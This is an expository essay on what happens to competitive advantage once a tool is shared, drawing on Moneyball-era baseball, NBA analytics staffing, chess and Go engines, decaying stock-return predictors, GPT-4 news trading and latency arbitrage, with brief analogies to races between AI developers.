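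Researchers disagree about whether teams began paying free agents more for their on-base percentage. Congdon-Hohman and Lanning found that it had no clear effect on free agents' salaries in 1998–2000 but a clear one in 2008–10. Brown, Link and Rubin (2017), in *Moneyball After 10 Years*, also found that players with a high on-base percentage came to be paid more for it. But Holmes, Simmons and Berri (2018), in *Moneyball and the baseball players' labor market*, found no such increase in new free-agent contracts after 2003.

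Pinheiro and Szymanski (2022), in *All Runs Are Created Equal*, doubt that there was ever a mispricing to correct. They used every event in every game from 1996 to 2015 to work out how many runs each kind of event was worth, then added up each batter's contribution. Free agents' pay matched their contribution both before and after *Moneyball*, whether the runs came from walks, singles or home runs. If that is right, Oakland must have found its cheap wins elsewhere, perhaps among players too young to be free agents.

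In *Moneyball Revisited* (2021), Yashiki and Nakazono reproduced Hakes and Sauer's original results, then rescaled the variables because a point of slugging percentage is not comparable with a point of on-base percentage. After rescaling, slugging mattered more for winning, and they concluded that clubs had begun to underpay for it after *Moneyball* was published. I don't think this settles the question of price, though.

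Rescaling a skill changes its estimated effects on wins and salary in much the same proportion, so it reveals little about whether clubs pay more per win for one skill than for another. *Major league baseball's Moneyball at age 15* (2019) used 45 seasons of data and confirmed that on-base percentage matters for winning. The claim that clubs underpaid for it is less certain, and the claim that they corrected the mistake within a year is the least certain of the three.

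### Money and winning

In the two-club example, money matters more once everyone knows the method. Hakes and Sauer expected the same of the real league, and reported that payroll had become a better predictor of wins. Baumer and Zimbalist repeated the analysis with the league's official payroll figures and found no lasting change. Differences in payroll accounted for 17% of the variation in teams' winning percentages in 1985–97, 30% in 1998–2002, 26% in 2003–07 and 17% in 2008–12. Baumer and Zimbalist suggest that the high figure around 2000 may reflect a widening gap in clubs' revenues and an unusually successful run by the New York Yankees.

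Rich clubs may not have pulled away because walks were only one of many areas where a club could find an advantage. Baumer and Zimbalist describe clubs guarding their newer analysis closely to keep each discovery to themselves for as long as possible. Arthur (2020), in *What free agent signings can teach us about player evaluation*, writes that even the most backward front office had at least a handful of analysts by then. Twenty years earlier, the writers at the website Baseball Prospectus had arguably been ahead of most teams. By 2020 the public saw a few measurements of each play, while teams' researchers got the full path of every person and object on the field. Everyone had learned the idea in Lewis's book, but the research that replaced it was more secret than before.

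### From finding players to improving them

In 2015 the league introduced Statcast, which tracks the ball and the players. Clubs then moved from looking for underpriced players to using measurements to improve their own, according to *DePodesta left MLB in 2015. How has the game changed since then?* (2025), published on the league's website. Starting pitchers' average fastball sped up from 92.8 to 94.2 miles an hour between 2015 and 2025. Batters learned to hit more balls into the air, and home runs rose by 15%. Pitchers also got more strikeouts, which offset much of the batters' gain in power, and teams scored only 4.7% more runs than they had ten years earlier.

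Clubs that started late could learn from other people's experiments. Several former Houston Astros executives had tried most of the new technology before they moved to the Baltimore Orioles, and according to the website, this helped them turn the club around quickly.

The contest also seems to have pushed pitchers to take more risks with their bodies. "Everyone is throwing as hard as they possibly can," said Justin Verlander, a veteran pitcher who thinks something needs to change. Injury rates have risen, though the website gives no figures. Starters completed six innings in 59% of their games in 2015 and in 39% in 2025, and the number of pitchers the league used in a season rose from 735 to 873. A pitcher who holds back to protect his arm may lose his place to one who doesn't, which is close to the choice a cautious developer faces in race models. But pitchers bear much of the harm themselves,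 while an AI developer also puts people outside the race at risk.

### What an extra analyst is worth in basketball

Basketball has better evidence on whether analysts still help once every team has some. *The Effect of Basketball Analytics Investment on National Basketball Association (NBA) Team Performance* (Wang, Sarker and Hosoi, 2025) counted the analysts at all 30 NBA teams over 12 seasons. The league had 11 at the start of the 2009–10 season and 132 in October 2022.

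The model compares each team with itself in other seasons and removes league-wide changes from year to year. It also accounts for salaries, injuries, experience, coaching changes and the schedule. An additional analyst was associated with about 1.25 more wins in an 82-game season, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 2.3. An extra win bought through player salaries cost about $9.3 million.

The estimate of 1.25 wins per analyst measures what a team gains on its rivals, so if all 30 teams hire one more analyst, the gains cancel out. A full season has 1,230 games and therefore 1,230 wins, however many analysts the league employs. The 121 analysts that teams added between 2009 and 2022 therefore could not have produced the roughly 150 extra wins that multiplying by 1.25 would suggest. The two makers of machine parts were in the same position, since each had to buy a tool that left neither ahead.

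The estimate is uncertain because a team that hires analysts may also be getting better run in other ways, and the model controls only for differences between teams that stay constant. The headcounts come from a website that compiles them from public sources, and they include some executives who like data. Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship without the adjustments for team and season. They also found no significant effect on playoff results.

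An earlier count by Vice suggested the opposite. Between 2013 and 2016, when the average number of analysts per team almost tripled, teams with more than two analysts won 1.9 fewer games a year than the rest. That result came almost entirely from the Philadelphia 76ers. Wang and colleagues cover many more seasons and adjust for more factors, so their estimate deserves more weight, but it is still one study with a wide margin of error.

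### The paradox of skill

When all competitors improve and become more alike, luck decides more of the results. Writers on sport and investing call this the *paradox of skill*. *Variance*, the square of the standard deviation, measures how spread out a set of numbers is. If skill and luck are independent, the variance in teams' wins is the variance due to skill plus the variance due to luck.

A baseball team with an even chance of winning each of its 162 games would win 81 on average, with a variance of 162 × ½ × ½ = 40.5 due to luck alone. Suppose the standard deviation of skill between teams starts at 12 wins and then halves.

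| | Variance from skill | Variance from luck | Luck's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams differ by 12 wins | 144 | 40.5 | 22% |
| Teams differ by 6 wins | 36 | 40.5 | 53% |

This calculation doesn't use the average level of play. *Breaking down team payroll disparity in MLB* (2026), on the league's website, reports that players' skill keeps increasing, but that could happen whether teams were growing closer together or further apart. In Wang and colleagues' basketball data, the standard deviation of wins is 12.2, which gives a variance of about 150. Luck would contribute about 20.5 of that over 82 games, or 14%. So basketball teams still differ a great deal in ability, even though they all employ analysts.

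When teams are more evenly matched, luck matters more, but each team can also gain more by improving. Suppose two baseball clubs compete for one playoff place, and the luck in the difference between their win totals has a standard deviation of 9 wins. If one club is better by 12 wins, it finishes ahead 90.9% of the time, and improving by one more win raises that to 92.6%. If the clubs are level, the same improvement takes either of them from 50% to 54.4%, a gain about two and a half times as large. In Gan's contest formula, too, a month's head start is worth most to a lab whose rival is close.

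### League rules and spending

Sports leagues also deliberately keep their teams evenly matched by giving weak teams an early choice of young players in the draft and sharing revenue between clubs. The NBA restricts what a team can spend on its roster as well. Baseball's 2002 labor agreement increased revenue sharing and introduced a new tax on high payrolls, just before *Moneyball* appeared, so the weaker link between payroll and winning after 2002 may be due more to those rules than to statistics. Congdon-Hohman and Lanning point out that the league also tightened drug testing in stages between 2003 and 2006, which could have changed what clubs paid for power while they were learning to value walks.

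AI developers have no league that gives the last-placed lab first pick of the year's best researchers, so shared tools alone might leave labs further apart than baseball clubs. Baseball wins are also zero-sum, whereas AI labs can all increase their revenue by finding new customers.

When rivals caught up, baseball clubs lost one advantage but kept spending to look for others. INFORMS (2021), a society for operations researchers, listed 17 analysts and sports scientists at the Los Angeles Dodgers, compared with 12 people in scouting and player development. In *New Front Office Data Shows Teams Are Keeping Scouts* (2025), Arthur reports that teams were keeping their scouts while also hiring other staff.

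The league itself arranged something closer to a truce. Clubs had been hiring outside firms to collect private data on minor-league players, according to Front Office Sports' *MLB Teams Fear League Will Pick Winners and Losers in Tech* (2025). The league decided to take over those contracts from 2026 and give all 30 clubs the same data, saying that it wanted a level playing field. Some team employees feared that this would suppress innovation, and one thought clubs might hire fewer researchers as a result. The plan resembles Gan's case of complete publication, in which no lab can gain by learning something first, but it covers only the data, and each club can still keep its findings private.

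## Chess and Go after every player had the same engine

Chess players have less analysis to hide from one another than baseball clubs do, because the best chess analysis comes from programs that anyone can download. These programs, called *engines*, evaluate positions and choose moves. Since the 2000s, anyone with a home computer has been able to run an engine that plays better than the world champion. This is about as close as any contest has come to universal access to superhuman AI. Tournaments ban engines during play, but players can study with them freely beforehand.

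### From special machines to free programs

The first commercial chess computer went on sale in 1977 for $200, or about $1,000 in today's money. Western Europeans could buy such machines from the start, but Soviet players had to wait until 1989 (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*). *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this delay to study more than 20,000 players and found that the computers improved people's play by substituting for scarce human training partners. The players who benefited were weaker than the machines, so the best players gained little.

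In 1997 IBM's specialist machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) tracked the strongest engine available to players. In 2002 that engine reached the top human rating of 1985, and by 2006 it had reached the highest rating any human achieved up to 2021.

The next advance came from neural networks that learned by playing against themselves. In late 2017 AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading free engine, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. DeepMind never released AlphaZero and at first published only ten of its games. But an open-source engine using the same approach, Leela Chess Zero, appeared within months (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*). Leela won the engine championship in 2019, and Stockfish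 regained the title in 2020 after adding a neural network.

Go, which has far more possible moves than chess, went through the same change faster. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and a public program called Leela surpassed the best humans in February 2017.

| Private system | What the public got | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Home engines as strong as the best humans, 2002–06 | 5 to 9 years |
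| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Leela, February 2017 | 11 months |
| AlphaZero, December 2017 | Leela Chess Zero, 2018 | About a year at most |

An individual player's advantage from preparation can be much briefer. A player who prepares a strong new opening move can surprise an opponent with it once. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) notes that one public database collects about 35,000 tournament games a month, so rivals can soon look up the move and use an engine to find the best reply.

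### More draws, but the same ranking

Chess ratings measure players' strength relative to one another. The *Elo* system uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict their scores, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A player rated 200 points higher should average about 0.76 per game. If both players improve by the equivalent of 100 rating points, the difference is still 200 and neither rating changes.

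Draws can show an improvement that ratings miss, because strong players draw more often than weak ones. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined 3.9 million tournament games from before and after September 2020, when Stockfish 12 brought neural networks to ordinary laptops for free. The share of draws rose from about 24% to 28%, while the spread of ratings hardly changed. By late 2021, players rated 2000 drew as often as players rated 2144 had before the pandemic. Players rated 1700 drew as often as those rated 1906 had, so weaker players seem to have gained more.

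This narrowed the favourite's advantage a little. In a game between players rated 2100 and 1900, the stronger player's expected score fell from 0.70 to 0.67. But a player's rank before the pandemic predicted their rank three years later about as well as in earlier years, and the predictions differed by at most 0.2 percentile points.

The new engine may not have caused all of this. Ben-Moshe and Genesove could not see who used engines or how, and the pandemic also changed how people practised. But they found the same four-point rise when they compared games between the same two players with the same colours, so a change in who was playing can't explain most of it. The rise also lasted until their data ended in late 2023, which makes rustiness after the lockdowns an unlikely cause.

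The new engines had no visible effect on the very best players. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with a modern engine's choices. The top 20 players became steadily more accurate from the mid-1990s until the early 2010s, but did not improve after neural networks arrived. Older engines were already far better than any human, so these players may have had little left to learn from stronger ones. The test was also short, since the data ended about a year after Stockfish 12 came out and the pandemic had disrupted tournaments.

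The accuracy of the top 20 players had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine. That is weak evidence that engines made them more accurate, because any two things that rise over the same decades will be correlated. A better clue comes from the best players under 20, whose accuracy jumped around 1999, when home computers and the internet were giving them strong engines and large collections of games.

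Players also began reaching the top younger and from more places. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, at 15 years and 6 months in 1958, and nobody beat that record until 1991. By 2002 the record had fallen to 12 years and 7 months, and it is now 12 years and 4 months. Magnus Carlsen, who became world champion in 2013, came from Norway, which had little chess tradition. Bilalić and colleagues attribute such changes to the internet as well as to engines, since a talented child no longer needed a large chess library or strong opponents nearby.

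*Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* puts the share of draws at elite level as high as 65–75%. Carlsen drew 83 games (66%) in his record run of 125 without a loss, from 2018 to 2020. Even the best player in the world finds it hard to win when preparation removes most mistakes.

### How Go players improved

Go shows the effect of learning from a superhuman program more clearly than chess does, because earlier Go programs were far too weak to help professionals. Choi and colleagues analysed 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. For each of a player's first 15 moves in a game, they calculated how much the move lowered the chance of winning compared with the program's best move. The average loss was 2.47 percentage points a move before the Go program Leela was released, and it fell by 0.76 points, or about 30%, afterwards. Players also made a third fewer serious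 errors.

Players at every level improved. Those in the top tenth cut their average loss by up to 45% and those near the bottom by up to 49%, so the gap between them narrowed slightly. Everyone could use the same program, but players under 27 gained more from it than older ones. Their win rate against older opponents rose from 53.1% before Leela to 58.5% afterwards. Other differences between the players account for part of that rise, and Choi and colleagues attribute about 2.4 points of it to the program.

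Professionals could not use the program during a match, so any gain had to come from what they had learned. None of these comparisons includes players with no access at all to the new programs. An earlier study by Shin and colleagues, which Bilalić and colleagues describe, came closer. Korean players who had no access to the programs during military service did not improve significantly, while players with access got better.

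Memorising the openings the program plays most explains at most part of the improvement. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. It rose even among the 60% of moves that differed from the program's top-ranked move. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position no professional has faced before.

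Players also began leaving familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, a move that broke from those sequences lowered the player's chance of winning by 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was only 0.09 points. Access to the same engine seems to have encouraged experiments and made them better, although it could have made everyone play alike. Shin and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the novelty itself caused the improvement.

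### What still separates the players

A chess player who has studied with an engine must still remember what it recommended and find good moves alone once the opponent does something unexpected. Players, unlike engines, also get tired and emotional. Some training concentrates on these human limits. Fraser's *The Grandmasters Who Never Read a Chess Book* describes how grandmaster Sindarov's coach has players work at the board without a computer for eight hours a day, for up to two weeks.

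Neural-network engines also changed how players prepare. Players sometimes doubted earlier engines' judgment of slow, strategic positions. Ben-Moshe and Genesove write that the new engines almost entirely removed that doubt, so players now spend their time trying to understand the engine's recommendations instead of questioning them.

When everyone trusts the same recommendation, though, the second-best move can be the better choice. Suppose the engine's top-ranked opening gives White an expected score of 55% against an opponent who has never studied it, but 50% against one who has. The second-ranked opening gives 53%, and nobody has studied it. White should then pick the second opening whenever the opponent is more than 40% likely to have studied the first. Leading players sometimes choose modest openings for this reason, accepting a slightly lower engine evaluation to reach a position where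 both sides have to think for themselves. AlphaZero's games inspired Carlsen to give up pieces for long-term advantages more often. His results in 2018 and 2019 were superb, but his moves were no more accurate than they had been in 2012 and 2013.

Money can still buy better preparation. Top players hire assistants, known as seconds, to search for new ideas, and a faster computer can examine more positions in the same time. These are complementary assets, like the cleaner production data that gave one of the machine-part makers an edge. The studies of chess results don't measure how much this spending helps, so they don't show whether it helps more now that the engines are free.

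### When the engines play

Most of the evidence from chess and Go is about players who train with AI, and AI that does the work itself could have quite different effects. Carlsen would have to play about 1,000 games against a recent version of Stockfish to have a chance of winning one, according to Bilalić and colleagues. A player who secretly used an engine in a tournament would therefore have an enormous advantage, but only while the opponent had no engine. Chess players also put nobody outside the game at risk, so their choices can't show whether close rivals become careless.

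Competitions that allow engines during play are a closer comparison. Krakowski and colleagues compared 112 people's games in these competitions with the same people's ordinary tournament games.

| Who chooses the moves | Games drawn | Does a player's own chess rating predict the result? |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 39% | Yes, strongly |
| People consulting engines | 54% | Hardly at all |
| Engines that people have set up | 77% | No effect found |

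In ordinary games, a rating about 180 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by 22 percentage points. Once players could consult engines, that advantage almost disappeared. A higher-rated engine didn't help noticeably either, since all the good ones were free or cost about $60.

But players who had done well in earlier competitions of this kind, by choosing, adjusting and working with their engines skilfully, kept doing well. A typical difference in that skill changed the chance of winning a game with engine advice by 7.6 percentage points, and being good at ordinary chess did not help anyone acquire it. Krakowski and colleagues could not find a single explanation of what the successful players were doing, perhaps because those players kept their settings secret. The shared tool had removed one advantage and created another that was harder to copy. The evidence is thinnest for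 games that engines played alone, since there were only 122 of them.

The gaps between the best engines are small, but a championship still has only one winner. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* gives a draw rate of 95% between top engines, so a 100-game match would have about five decisive games. An engine that won four of them and lost one would take the title by 51.5 points to 48.5, a difference of about ten rating points. Two equal engines would split five decisive games at least that unevenly more than a third of the time, so luck can also decide a title.

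Leads among the top chess engines have been short, and the champion changed between 2019 and 2020, but developers kept trying to regain the lead. Engines overtook the best humans in the 2000s, and Stockfish 16 is now about 700 rating points above Carlsen. The latest gains have not visibly helped top players, and selling an engine brings little profit when its best rivals are free. Without further improvement, an engine would soon stop winning championships, though it would still be a superb teacher.

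## Stock-market strategies after they are published

Investors can destroy an advantage by using it, because buying an underpriced share raises its price and leaves less profit for the next buyer. Traders can move a share price in minutes, whereas baseball clubs took years to bid up the salaries of players who drew walks.

Finance researchers have published hundreds of trading methods. Many rely on a *return predictor*, an observable fact about a company or its shares that has tended to be followed by higher or lower returns. For example, companies that invested heavily have tended to earn their shareholders less than companies that invested little. An investor could therefore buy shares in companies that invest little and *short* those that invest heavily, which means borrowing their shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Because we know when each method was published,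 we can compare what it earned before and after every rival could read about it.

### Why a good trade stops working

Suppose a share trades at $90, but a careful reading of the company's accounts shows that it is worth $100. In a month the company will announce its earnings, and everyone will see what the share is worth. Each trader who does the analysis now spends $3,000 on it and buys 1,000 shares, which raises the price by $2. For simplicity, assume that all the traders pay the final price.

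| Traders | Price they pay | Profit per share | Profit per trader | After paying for the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $92 | $8 | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $94 | $6 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $96 | $4 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 4 | $98 | $2 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| 5 | $100 | $0 | $0 | −$3,000 |

A fourth trader would lose money, so the buying stops at three and the price stays at $96. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that some gap of this kind has to remain. If prices were always right, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and then nothing would keep prices right. The advantage of being well informed can't vanish entirely, though what remains may cover little more than the cost of the research.

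If a new tool cuts the cost of the analysis to $1,000, a fourth trader joins in and the price rises to $98. Each trader then makes $2,000 before costs and $1,000 after them, the same profit each of the three made before. The tool makes the price more accurate but doesn't make the traders richer, much like the tool shared by the two makers of machine parts.

### What happened to 97 predictors

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 peer-reviewed studies. For most predictors, they calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and shorting the fifth with the lowest.

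| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used in the original study | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After those data ended, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated declines come from comparing each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from declines calculated from the averages alone.

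The period between the end of the original data and publication helps separate luck from copying. A researcher who tries enough predictors will find some that worked by chance, and these lose their apparent advantage as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has read the article. Copying should mostly start with publication. Luck can therefore explain at most the 26% fall in returns before publication, and McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the research. Some investors read early drafts, so luck may explain less than 26% and copying more than 32 points.

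The details fit this account fairly well. Returns fell most for the predictors that had looked most profitable, and the returns that remained were lower where the shares were cheap to trade. Short sellers also became more active in the shares that the strategies bet against. But copying seems to have been slow. Returns stayed roughly at their level from just before publication for two years, then dropped again in the third.

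The 42% that survived is measured before trading costs, so a reader of the journals could not have collected it. *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* estimates that the average predictor's expected return after trading costs has been 0.04% a month since 2005, and the fees for borrowing shares to short would probably eliminate that. An investor must also decide how much money to put into each new strategy. In *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025) made that decision using only data from before publication, and the average gain over simply holding the market was close to zero.

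### Did publication cause the fall?

The main challenge to McLean and Pontiff comes from a computer search that used no financial theory. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) generated 29,000 accounting ratios and selected those that would have predicted returns in the years each published study covered. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the mined ones kept 51%. The two groups also faded at about the same speed. Because ratios from a blind search decayed much like those from leading journals, it's hard to be sure that publication caused the decay.

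Returns may have fallen because markets were becoming more efficient in general. Ratios that the search would have picked out in 1980 kept their full returns on average from 1981 to 2004, but those returns then fell to about 40% of their original level. That timing seems to fit the arrival of the internet and cheap trading better than a response to particular articles. However, McLean and Pontiff had removed any change that affected all their predictors in the same month and still found that returns fell 53% after publication. Many of the mined ratios were also versions of ideas that academics published, so traders copying the articles could have reduced those returns too.

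Luck is a weaker explanation for the decline. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) reviews estimates that attribute only 10% to 15% of the original returns to luck. The rest of the decline was a real change in the market, however the knowledge spread. There is also little doubt about the size of the decline. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) reports that risk-adjusted performance fell by about half across 72 strategies. Recently published strategies decayed most, perhaps because investors now move money in faster or because more of the recent strategies were flukes.

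Daily share prices provide better evidence that publication matters. *Publication Effect* (Ivković and Zekhnini, 2026) identifies the dates on which companies released the figures behind 34 accounting predictors. Before a predictor was published, share prices moved slowly in the direction it implied. After publication, most of the adjustment came within a few days of the release. If the predictors had been flukes, prices would not have reacted. Ivković and Zekhnini argue that publication makes it easier to work out which figures matter, which is equivalent to cutting the cost of analysis in the example above.

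Investors can't always use a method they have read about, though. In *Anomalies Across the Globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2020) studied 241 predictors of stock returns in 39 countries and found that profits reliably declined after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere could read the same journals, but Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading kept them from competing the profits away in other countries.

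### August 2007

McLean and Pontiff also found that the returns of published predictors began to move together. Investors who learn from the same articles end up owning the same shares, which can be dangerous if one of them has to sell in a hurry.

*Quantitative funds*, or quants, choose their investments with statistical models. In 2007 many of them held one large set of shares and shorted another of equal value, so that general market moves would roughly cancel out. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes how these funds suffered severe losses on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, while other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses. Most of the quants kept losing on Thursday, but on Friday prices moved much of the way back. By the following week, the press was reporting that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds had lost between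 5% and 30% for the month. Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

Khandani and Lo think that one or a few large investors started the August 2007 losses by selling out fast, possibly to raise cash after losses on mortgages and other credit. Their sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and their purchases to close short positions pushed up the prices of shares those funds had bet against. Those funds then hit their own loss limits and sold too, which caused losses at other funds. Many had cut their positions by Friday 10 August and missed part of the recovery. Simulations in Khandani and Lo's 2011 follow-up, which has the same title, pointed to a brief bout of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also suggested that firms that normally absorb such orders began pulling back on 8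 August. This evidence is all indirect because the funds kept their trades secret.

Copying had also already made the funds more fragile. As more money went into the same strategies, profits shrank, and funds borrowed more to keep paying the returns their investors expected. Suppose a fund has $100 million of investors' money and needs to earn $10 million a year. Ignoring the cost of borrowing, it needs positions worth $200 million if its strategy returns 5%, and $400 million if copying cuts the return to 2.5%. With the larger positions, a 5% loss costs investors 20% of their money instead of 10%.

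In the race models of Armstrong and Gan, a smaller prize makes competitors more careful. The quants' prize had shrunk too, but they took more risk because they had promised a certain return. An AI developer that has borrowed heavily, or that has told investors to expect a certain revenue, might also take more risk if cheap copies forced it to lower its prices.

### Language models read the news

ChatGPT let ordinary investors analyse financial news in a way that had previously required specialists. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, took a large set of headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024 and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. The version they tested was trained on text up to September 2021, so its training data did not include the returns that followed. This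 matters because *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that a query designed to detect a model's recall could predict returns by itself. The same paper repeated the headline test with a different news source and found, as Lopez-Lira and Tang had, that the model's answers predicted the next day's returns.

With each day's good-news or bad-news shares taken as a group, GPT-4 got the direction of the market's first reaction right on about 90% of days. Nobody could have traded on that, since the reaction had already happened. But prices kept drifting the same way for another day or two, especially for small companies and after bad news. Buying on good news and shorting on bad earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs, but only firms with very low costs, such as professional market makers, could have made a profit.

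The *Sharpe ratio* compares a strategy's average return, above that of a safe investment, with how much the return varies. A higher ratio means more reward for the risk. The ratio for the GPT-4 strategy fell throughout the period:

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang link this to the spread of language models but call the evidence suggestive. The timing is also a reason for caution, because the largest drop came before most investors had ChatGPT (released in November 2022) or GPT-4 (March 2023). A lucky final quarter of 2021 might explain some of that drop, and a few funds were already using earlier models. The later declines are easier to attribute to copying.

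The strategy also performed better with more advanced models. Over the whole period, it had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 with GPT-4 and 1.66 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, while most of the basic models lost money. An investor with the newest model could still have had an edge over rivals who had only the previous one.

### Do funds that adopt AI stay ahead?

Funds rarely disclose how they use language models, so Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, inferred it from the funds' trades. They had ChatGPT extract information from companies' conference calls with investors, then measured how much better that information explained a fund's trades than ordinary financial data did. By this measure, 21% of hedge fund companies had adopted generative AI in 2022 and nearly 60% in 2024. Companies that relied heavily on generative AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points more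 a year, after adjusting for risk, than those that relied on it little.

Everyone could use ChatGPT, but the gains went to large, established hedge funds, particularly those that had hired AI specialists before it came out. Smaller and younger hedge funds and other kinds of investment company saw no significant gains. The public tool widened the gap between competitors because some already had complementary assets, such as AI specialists, that helped them profit from it.

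A longer history suggests that such gains fade. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) identified hedge funds that said in their strategy descriptions that they used AI to generate predictions and trading signals. Before 2017, these funds beat other hedge funds by about half a percentage point a month, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). After that, their lead was too small to distinguish from zero. Funds that had adopted AI early lost their lead along with the rest.

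These findings are compatible because Sheng and colleagues measured roughly the first two years of a new tool, while Chen, Sialm and Xu mostly measured what happened to older ones. If generative AI follows the same pattern, the gains of 2023 and 2024 should shrink as more funds learn to use it well. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* estimates that a trading signal loses half its value in about 18 months when 70% of institutions use AI, compared with five to seven years before AI. But its data are simulated, so the 18-month figure follows from the model's assumptions and has not been observed.

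The evidence is mixed on whether AI is pushing funds into the same trades. In the 2026 paper, the average correlation between two AI funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds, which suggests that AI funds were trading quite differently from one another. But an earlier version, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), reported that AI funds moved together more than others. Low correlations in normal times are only partly reassuring, because few people realised how crowded the quants' positions were until August 2007.

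Crowded trades have continued to cause losses. Reuters' *Systematic hedge funds hit with daily losses in October, says Goldman Sachs* (2025) reported that quantitative funds were down about 1.8% for the month after rushing to leave the same positions. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds see worst drawdown since October as crowded trades unwind* (2026) described a fall of around 1% in the first half of January. Hedgeweek also reported that a reversal in AI-related shares in July 2026 cut the funds' gains for the year from 14.4% to 10.8%. These losses were much smaller than those of 2007, and none of the reports shows that AI was choosing the trades.

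### On to the next method

Copying has made known methods much less profitable, but investors have kept looking for new ones. According to NBER, AI-driven funds held roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of American hedge fund assets from 2014 to 2020, and 1.2% to 1.4% from 2022 to 2024. Their share more than doubled after their average advantage had disappeared. A fund manager whose best strategy has just appeared in a journal has less reason to spend money on it and more reason to look for an unpublished one.

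Traders can also stay ahead with a method everyone knows by acting faster. Once a predictor is public and prices adjust within days, most of the remaining profit goes to whoever trades first. Some firms now compete over fractions of a second.

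## High-speed trading, where shared technology did not end the race

*High-frequency trading* firms use computers to buy and sell faster than a person can read a price. They rent space beside the same exchanges and subscribe to the same price feeds, but this shared technology has not ended the race between them. Firms that once competed over thousandths of a second now compete over billionths.

### How a trader picks off a stale price

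Suppose a fund that holds the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trades in New York, and futures contracts on the same index trade in Chicago. The two prices should move together because both depend on the same index.

1. A *market maker*, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell, offers 1,000 shares of the fund in New York at $500.01 each.
2. The futures price jumps in Chicago. The fund's shares are now worth $500.05, and the New York offer is out of date, or *stale*.
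3. The market maker sends a message cancelling its offer. At almost the same moment, several other firms send orders to buy at $500.01.
4. The exchange handles the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message comes first, that buyer makes 4 cents a share, or $40, and the others get nothing. If the cancellation comes first, no buyer gets anything.

Traders call this *latency arbitrage*, or sniping. Latency is the delay before a computer's response takes effect. Every firm here saw the same public price and drew the same conclusion, so the winner had no better information or analysis than the losers.

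The reward depends entirely on rank, as these cases show for two buyers who are both faster than the market maker:

| A's order arrives after | B's order arrives after | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 seconds | $40 | $0 |
| 100 microseconds | 101 microseconds | $40 | $0 |
| 100 microseconds | 99 microseconds | $0 | $40 |

A microsecond is a millionth of a second. In the second row, A is 10,000 times faster than in the first and its lead is a millionth as large, but it still earns $40. In the third row, A is as fast as in the second but earns nothing.

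The $40 comes from the market maker, which passes the cost on to its ordinary customers. If it loses $40 to a sniper once for every 40 ordinary trades, it has to charge an extra dollar on each of those trades to break even.

### Faster equipment and the same prize

Suppose two equally fast firms share $10 million a year from sniping. A new connection costs $2 million a year and always beats the old one.

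| | A's yearly profit | B's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither buys the connection | $5 million | $5 million |
| Only A buys it | $8 million | $0 |
| Both buy it | $3 million | $3 million |

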